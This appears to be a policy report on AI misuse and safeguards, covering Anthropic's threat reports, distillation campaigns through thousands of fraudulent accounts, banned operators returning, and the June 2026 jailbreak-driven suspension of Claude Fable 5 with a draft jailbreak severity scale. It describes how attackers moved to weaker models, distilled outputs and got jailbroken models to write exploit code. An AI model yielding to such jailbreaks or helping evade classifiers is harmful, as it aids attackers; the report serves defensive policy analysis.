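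The share of attackers with medium or higher scores rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. The choice of accounts could also matter, because Anthropic included only the 832 it knew enough about to analyse (*What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026). Anthropic's safety classifiers also contributed to the scores, so a change in what they detect could look like a change in the attackers.

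Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations, and a French-speaking hacktivist working alone targeted 42 and broke into at least 14. Anthropic says it disrupted all three operations and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, but in each case the attackers had already broken into some of their targets.

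Only one case in that report, a distillation campaign, involved Fable or Mythos models. This is mildly encouraging, but the report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of that period. A careful attacker might not have been caught so soon.

One biology case gives better evidence that strong safeguards change what people do. A researcher outside the US spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help. The safeguards did not stop the project, but they appear to have limited how much Claude contributed to it.

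### Distillation campaigns

The largest campaigns that Anthropic has disclosed were attempts to copy its models. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as reported by Miller (2026), in *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models*. By September it had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers, including all three from February. It published totals for five of them:

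| Developer | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure given |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

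The totals cover such different periods that they can't be used to rank the developers. DeepSeek's campaign averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, several times Moonshot's rate if Moonshot was active for the whole three months.

Anthropic has to link accounts because each account's traffic can look normal even in a large campaign. In Xiaomi's campaign, each account sent about 13 requests a day if the requests were spread evenly, fewer than many ordinary users send. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each account averaged about 850, which a busy software company could easily match.

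Models distilled from Claude lack its safeguards and can be dangerous. In Anthropic's research, distilling a frontier model could help another model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects. A classifier that blocks dangerous questions therefore can't prevent this.

Anthropic blocks requests when it is confident they belong to a distillation campaign. It also now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the stolen text less useful for training. With Fable 5.1, it blocked a common way of extracting the full reasoning, but at first only for new API accounts, to avoid disrupting existing customers.

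When a request to Fable 5 is flagged as distillation, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This protects Fable 5's answers, but a rival may also want Opus 4.8's answers. Zhipu, for example, ran a campaign in June to collect that model's reasoning.

According to Anthropic, Zhipu also tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up after the safeguards made the results worse, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because it considered their safeguards weaker. This is unusually direct evidence that safeguards deterred a well-funded attacker, though the attacker moved to easier targets rather than stopping. Other developers have the same problem. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to distillation since early 2025 and that Google published a report on it in 2026.

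Outsiders can't easily check these accusations because Anthropic holds the logs, and Anthropic competes with the developers it names. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. The evidence that somebody ran large networks of fraudulent accounts is probably stronger than the evidence about who used each exchange and which models they trained on it.

### Banned users who return

Bans make attacks more expensive, which matters least to organisations that can afford thousands of accounts. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. SenseTime, another of the seven developers, bought some of its transcripts from data vendors, so Anthropic had no SenseTime account to ban for those conversations.

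Smaller operators also return after being banned. In May 2026, a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the network behind them, but the operator was back within days.

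The platform's users also continued to reach Claude through partners that had zero data retention. This supports Anthropic's case for keeping logs and helps explain why it limits the temporary exemption for Fable mainly to customers' internal applications. The real-time classifier had blocked the original requests, but with that defence alone Anthropic would have known only about one refused grant application, not the platform. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

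A ban may also come after a user has already obtained harmful help from the model. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, before Anthropic closed the group's accounts. By then it had built simulation tools that could run without Claude.

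Anthropic replies that no single safeguard is enough. After its biology cases, it concluded that safe access to its models' most advanced biological abilities would require checks on users and their institutions, as well as some data retention. The cases support the claim that classifiers alone are inadequate, since two of the five went largely unimpeded by design. They don't show how much data Anthropic needs to keep, or for how long. If an attacker spread a project over six months, most of the early evidence would be gone by the end unless something had been flagged.

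### What the companies can't see

Published cases include only attackers who were caught, so they probably overrepresent careless attackers relative to skilled ones. Anthropic describes its cases as notable examples rather than typical misuse. A rise in bans could mean attacks have increased or detection has improved. To tell which, a developer could have a red team run secret campaigns on the live service and measure how many its monitoring detects.

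Each company also sees only its own part of a campaign. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model for the profile pictures. Anthropic shared what it found with the other developers, who could then look for the studio's accounts on their own services.

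## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the scale for rating jailbreaks

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 a little over three days after its public release, because of a jailbreak that officials considered a threat to national security. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. Developers' plans allow for minor jailbreaks, but the industry had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks were minor. Anthropic and several other companies have since drafted a scale for rating them.

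### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the cyber safeguards. It had also told the government about the planned date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

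Within days, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. In *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, written after the model's return, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber still called that jailbreak "alleged". Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026) that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and that the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced either harmless answers or minor findings that weaker models could match. Pliny's claim and Anthropic's could both be true, since a user can get past a filter without getting anything dangerous.

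On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concern personally. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, would not discuss the conversation, saying only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

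Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive American technology, to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate them from other users in time, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

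The US had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned first, presumably because Anthropic knew who would be using it.

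### What the jailbreak produced

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest. The company concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, which the safeguards had blocked as part of their wide safety margin.

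Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking what ordinary defenders would ask, which was the model's intended use. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the research. Her opinion is better informed than most because she had read the report, but Anthropic was a party to the dispute.

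Anthropic's defence has two weaknesses. First, the company described the findings in its 12 June statement as a few simple flaws that were already known, and did not disclose the exploit demonstration until 30 June. Second, in a more detailed account of Fable 5's safeguards published after the model's return, Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual-use work that the classifiers should block. At least one of the answers therefore seems to have gone beyond the safety margin, even if a much weaker model could have written it.

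The other weakness is that the comparison covers only easy flaws. Weaker models could match what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, but the same technique might have worked on harder targets, where weaker models could not match it. Testing this would require trying the technique on software whose flaws only Fable 5 can find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to a Mythos-class model, but the comparison can't establish that by itself.

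### The case for the order

Nolan describes cyberattacks and unauthorised Chinese access to the model as two worries behind the order, besides the jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were less capable than Mythos, so the government did not regard them as national security threats. The official said that models at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, so that it could first make sure its national security systems were well enough protected.

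On that view, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is only partly relevant. A filter that fails on an easy request may also fail on a difficult one, and the possible damage is greater when the model is the most capable available. Officials may also have heard more than Anthropic knew about. CNAS refers to reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

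A source familiar with the government's thinking also accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. The complaint has some merit, because Anthropic's own plan depends on fixing jailbreaks quickly. But a company can't train a classifier against a threat that nobody has described to it, and according to the Anthropic source, nobody had described this one when the 90-minute deadline began. Both sources are anonymous and have a side to defend, so we can't tell from their accounts who was being unreasonable.

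The White House's position later hardened, at least for a time. *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026) relays a Wired report that officials wanted Anthropic to make Fable impossible to jailbreak, which security experts said nobody could do. Resilient Cyber points to a proof published that month by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST. Vassilev used an extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal mathematics, to argue that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

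The proof means that some successful prompt always exists. It doesn't show how much time or money it takes to find one, so it is compatible with the developers' aim of making the search slow and expensive. The government seems to have dropped the demand. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it still expected people to find jailbreaks in its models, and the controls ended the same day.

Anthropic objected mainly to the standard the government had applied. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model, no frontier developer could release anything new. OpenAI's planning for GPT-6 Astra supports this argument, since the company accepts that even universal jailbreaks probably exist. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. One person familiar with the matter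 told Axios that the order had created "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not dare to defy the White House.

Some critics of the safeguards had no connection with the government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that frontier models' safeguards are not robust and that researchers consistently find ways around them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose researchers found between tens and hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models they tested. Fable 5 was not one of those two, so this criticism fits some of Anthropic's competitors better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the jailbreak behind the suspension narrow and "alleged".

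The evidence on Fable 5 supports a more limited criticism. Within three days of release, its safeguards let through answers that Anthropic meant to block. Nobody has published evidence that those answers gave an attacker any new ability.

### The repair and the promises

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

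The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic had just found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the repair inconvenienced many programmers while barely hindering attackers, and it served mainly to reassure the government. But the repair was worth the inconvenience if the technique could be used for more than identifying those flaws, as officials suspected, because Opus 4.8 can't do the hardest work that Fable 5 can.

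The 18 days between the order and its removal are a poor measure of how quickly Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, because they included negotiations with the government and a joint review of the evidence as well as engineering.

Anthropic also promised government testers early access to any new model that materially advances abilities important to national security, and to the model's safeguards. Anthropic staff will work alongside the testers. The company also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it builds in response for testing, and send officials its threat reports before publication. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.

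These voluntary commitments extend an existing arrangement. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and the government had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. This earlier testing did not prevent the dispute, and the two still had no agreed way to describe how serious a particular finding was.

### How the severity scale works

Anthropic outlined a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks on 30 June and published a fuller draft soon after Fable 5 returned. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), covers only cybersecurity. It is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic was developing CJS with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its trusted access programme.

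A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the same technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
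| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

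Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak could be very hard to operate and still produce work that impresses an expert hacker. Reliability also affects capability gain. If only one answer in ten is correct and only an expert can tell which, the attacker still has to supply much of the expertise the model was supposed to provide.

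The rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level: 0 (none, or "informational"), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. With a hypothetical factor of four, a level 4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a level 1.

The rater can use judgement to raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced a single very dangerous output, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique was otherwise narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with other unresolved findings.

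### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In the example, someone jailbreaks an AI model at that time and gets it to find the flaw, which no other tool could have done. The jailbreak would score well above zero for capability gain because it gave the attacker an ability that nobody else had. If the technique worked only on Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, and the total might understate the danger. A rater could then raise the level because the output alone was so dangerous.

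Suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer. Log4Shell is famous, and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. Under the draft rules, scoring stops there and the jailbreak is level 0, even if the technique is public or works on the first try. The model behaved identically in both cases, but attackers can now get the same result without the model.

The jailbreak that led to the suspension would apparently also be rated "informational". If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain was zero. The government could accept every rule in the draft and still object, by arguing that Anthropic had measured the gain on targets that were too easy. With a shared scale, the two sides would at least have known what they disagreed about, and an experiment could have settled it.

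### Who sets the baseline

A zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so the rating depends heavily on which existing tools the rater counts. Anthropic's draft counts publicly deployed resources such as scanners, published attack software and other AI models. When Anthropic looked for weaker models that could match the results in Amazon's report, it counted its own Opus 4.8 for finding the flaws and five of its own models for the exploit demonstration. If a developer's own models count, releasing one with weak safeguards lowers the severity rating of jailbreaks in all the developer's stronger models.

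The comparison also has to give both models the same task. A weaker model that is shown the faulty part of a program may recognise a flaw that it would never have found by searching the whole program. Raters could make the comparison fairer by giving the weaker model the same starting point and budget, and by reporting how often it succeeded.

The baseline will also change, so a rating needs a date. A jailbreak that let attackers use GPT-6 Astra's ability to compromise AISI's Zero Energy network would have scored highly for capability gain when Astra came out. Once a widely available model without strong safeguards can do the same, that score should fall to zero. Downloadable models were about seven months behind in AISI's earlier comparison, so some ratings could be outdated within a year.

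An attack can do harm even when the jailbreak behind it gets a low rating. Most of the help that cheap models gave attackers in Britain in autumn 2026 would score zero for capability gain, although the victims still suffered losses. The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to the danger, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding what to patch first. It is less suitable for a government that wants to know how much danger the country faces.

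### When narrow jailbreaks add up

Suppose an attack takes five steps and an attacker has a separate narrow jailbreak for each. Each jailbreak might be level 1 by itself, but together they let the attacker complete all five steps, much as a universal jailbreak would. Adding up the ratings would understate this risk. If each level is four times as serious as the one below, five level 1 findings add up to less than a third of one level 3 finding (5/16 ≈ 0.31).

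Anthropic's rule on combinations partly addresses this problem by letting a rater raise a jailbreak's level when it connects with other open findings. But the rater has to know about those findings. An attacker who has privately collected five jailbreaks may expose only one by mistake, and the developer would then rate it without knowing about the other four.

A combination can also involve more than one company's models, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments. A developer that rates only its own model's contribution may reasonably give it a low score. Someone has to collect findings from several companies to see the larger risk, and confidentiality agreements can make that harder. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally unclear whether researchers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons-related bounty programmes may report a jailbreak to a second affected developer.

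The scale also gives little direct weight to how long a jailbreak keeps working. Days before Anthropic's outline, CNAS proposed a different set of four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three resemble Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability, but depth has no close counterpart. It separates jailbreaks that work for a single answer from those that survive a long conversation or a long agentic task. In its tests of Fable 5, AISI had a jailbreak for single questions within hours but took days to extend it to multi-step tasks. A depth rating would have recorded that difference, which matters a great deal to a campaign.

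### Developers as judges of their own failures

The rule against lowering a rating does little to constrain a developer that wants to play down a jailbreak, because the same developer chooses the scores that produce the minimum level. A zero for capability gain is enough to end the process.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to be lenient with themselves. Companies like to advertise that their models survived outside testing, and admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. A written record of a known danger might also help someone sue them for negligence. FAR.AI tests models for several frontier developers. In Gleave's experience, the companies listen but dispute how severe the problems are, and they decide alone when to update their safeguards.

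Some jailbreak reports may never be rated. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had any concrete way to report jailbreaks in August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

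The suspension seems to have improved Anthropic's terms for researchers who report jailbreaks, but only in cybersecurity. They can report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, though they aren't paid. Anthropic's programme for chemical and biological weapons pays participants but bars them from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even those it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the difference is due more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk. Some secrecy is easier to defend for weapons because a published method could do lasting damage, but that argument is weaker once the jailbreak has been fixed.

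Critics of self-rating disagree about who should rate jailbreaks instead. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry and assess its severity. The government would then match its response to the risk, ranging from a patch to identity checks or a complete loss of public access. These agencies have technical staff and don't sell models, but the government was also a party to the June dispute and acted within about a day of Amazon's call. A fixed procedure would help only if officials followed it under similar pressure.

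Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, rate them against one published standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant authorities at the same time. Their example is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws this way since 1988. Until a clearinghouse exists, they want developers to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Company leaders could overrule the expert, but they would have to approve each override personally and publish how often they did so.

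This is probably the most practical of the proposals, because it lets the developer make urgent repairs and has an independent body check the rating afterwards. The developer can start blocking a jailbreak within hours, without waiting for anyone to agree on its level. The independent rating matters more when someone wants to suspend a model, or when the developer wants to assure the public that nothing serious has happened.

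### Lessons from rating software flaws

Software companies have used CVSS for nearly two decades, and the results give some reason for caution. Resilient Cyber argues that organisations relied too heavily on its scores when deciding what to repair. A score describes how severe a flaw could be in theory, but ignores whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The US government has since replaced CVSS scores as the basis for its own agencies' repair deadlines with a method that considers such circumstances.

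Resilient Cyber thinks a jailbreak scale will need similar context. A jailbroken customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken model that can operate a company's main systems, even if the technique is the same. This objection applies most to businesses protecting their own AI systems. It matters less for the campaigns frontier developers worry about, where the attacker chooses what to connect the model to.

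Anthropic mentioned active use against power grids or banks as one mark of the most severe jailbreaks, but none of the scale's four axes measures whether anyone is already using a technique. The developer of a hosted model can check by searching its stored conversations for other users of the same method. If 40 accounts have used a jailbreak in the past week, the developer has good reason to treat it as urgent, whatever its discoverability score.

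### Adoption by late 2026

Anthropic appears to have applied the scale's ideas to its own models by September 2026. Its definition of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1 closely matches the scale's four axes.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum also proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Like Anthropic's draft, it resembles CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria overlap considerably with Anthropic's, although the two groups might have arrived at them separately, since both started from CVSS. The forum's proposal has a better chance of becoming a common standard because its members include OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named among its partners in June. Members would still have to use the system and publish their ratings.

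Other groups are working on broader systems. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security standards, has reached version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers problems such as corrupted training data as well as jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber considers OWASP the most natural organization to maintain a jailbreak scale, because companies would then not own the standard used to judge their own products. The founding members of the OWASP project include Resilient Cyber's author and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency.
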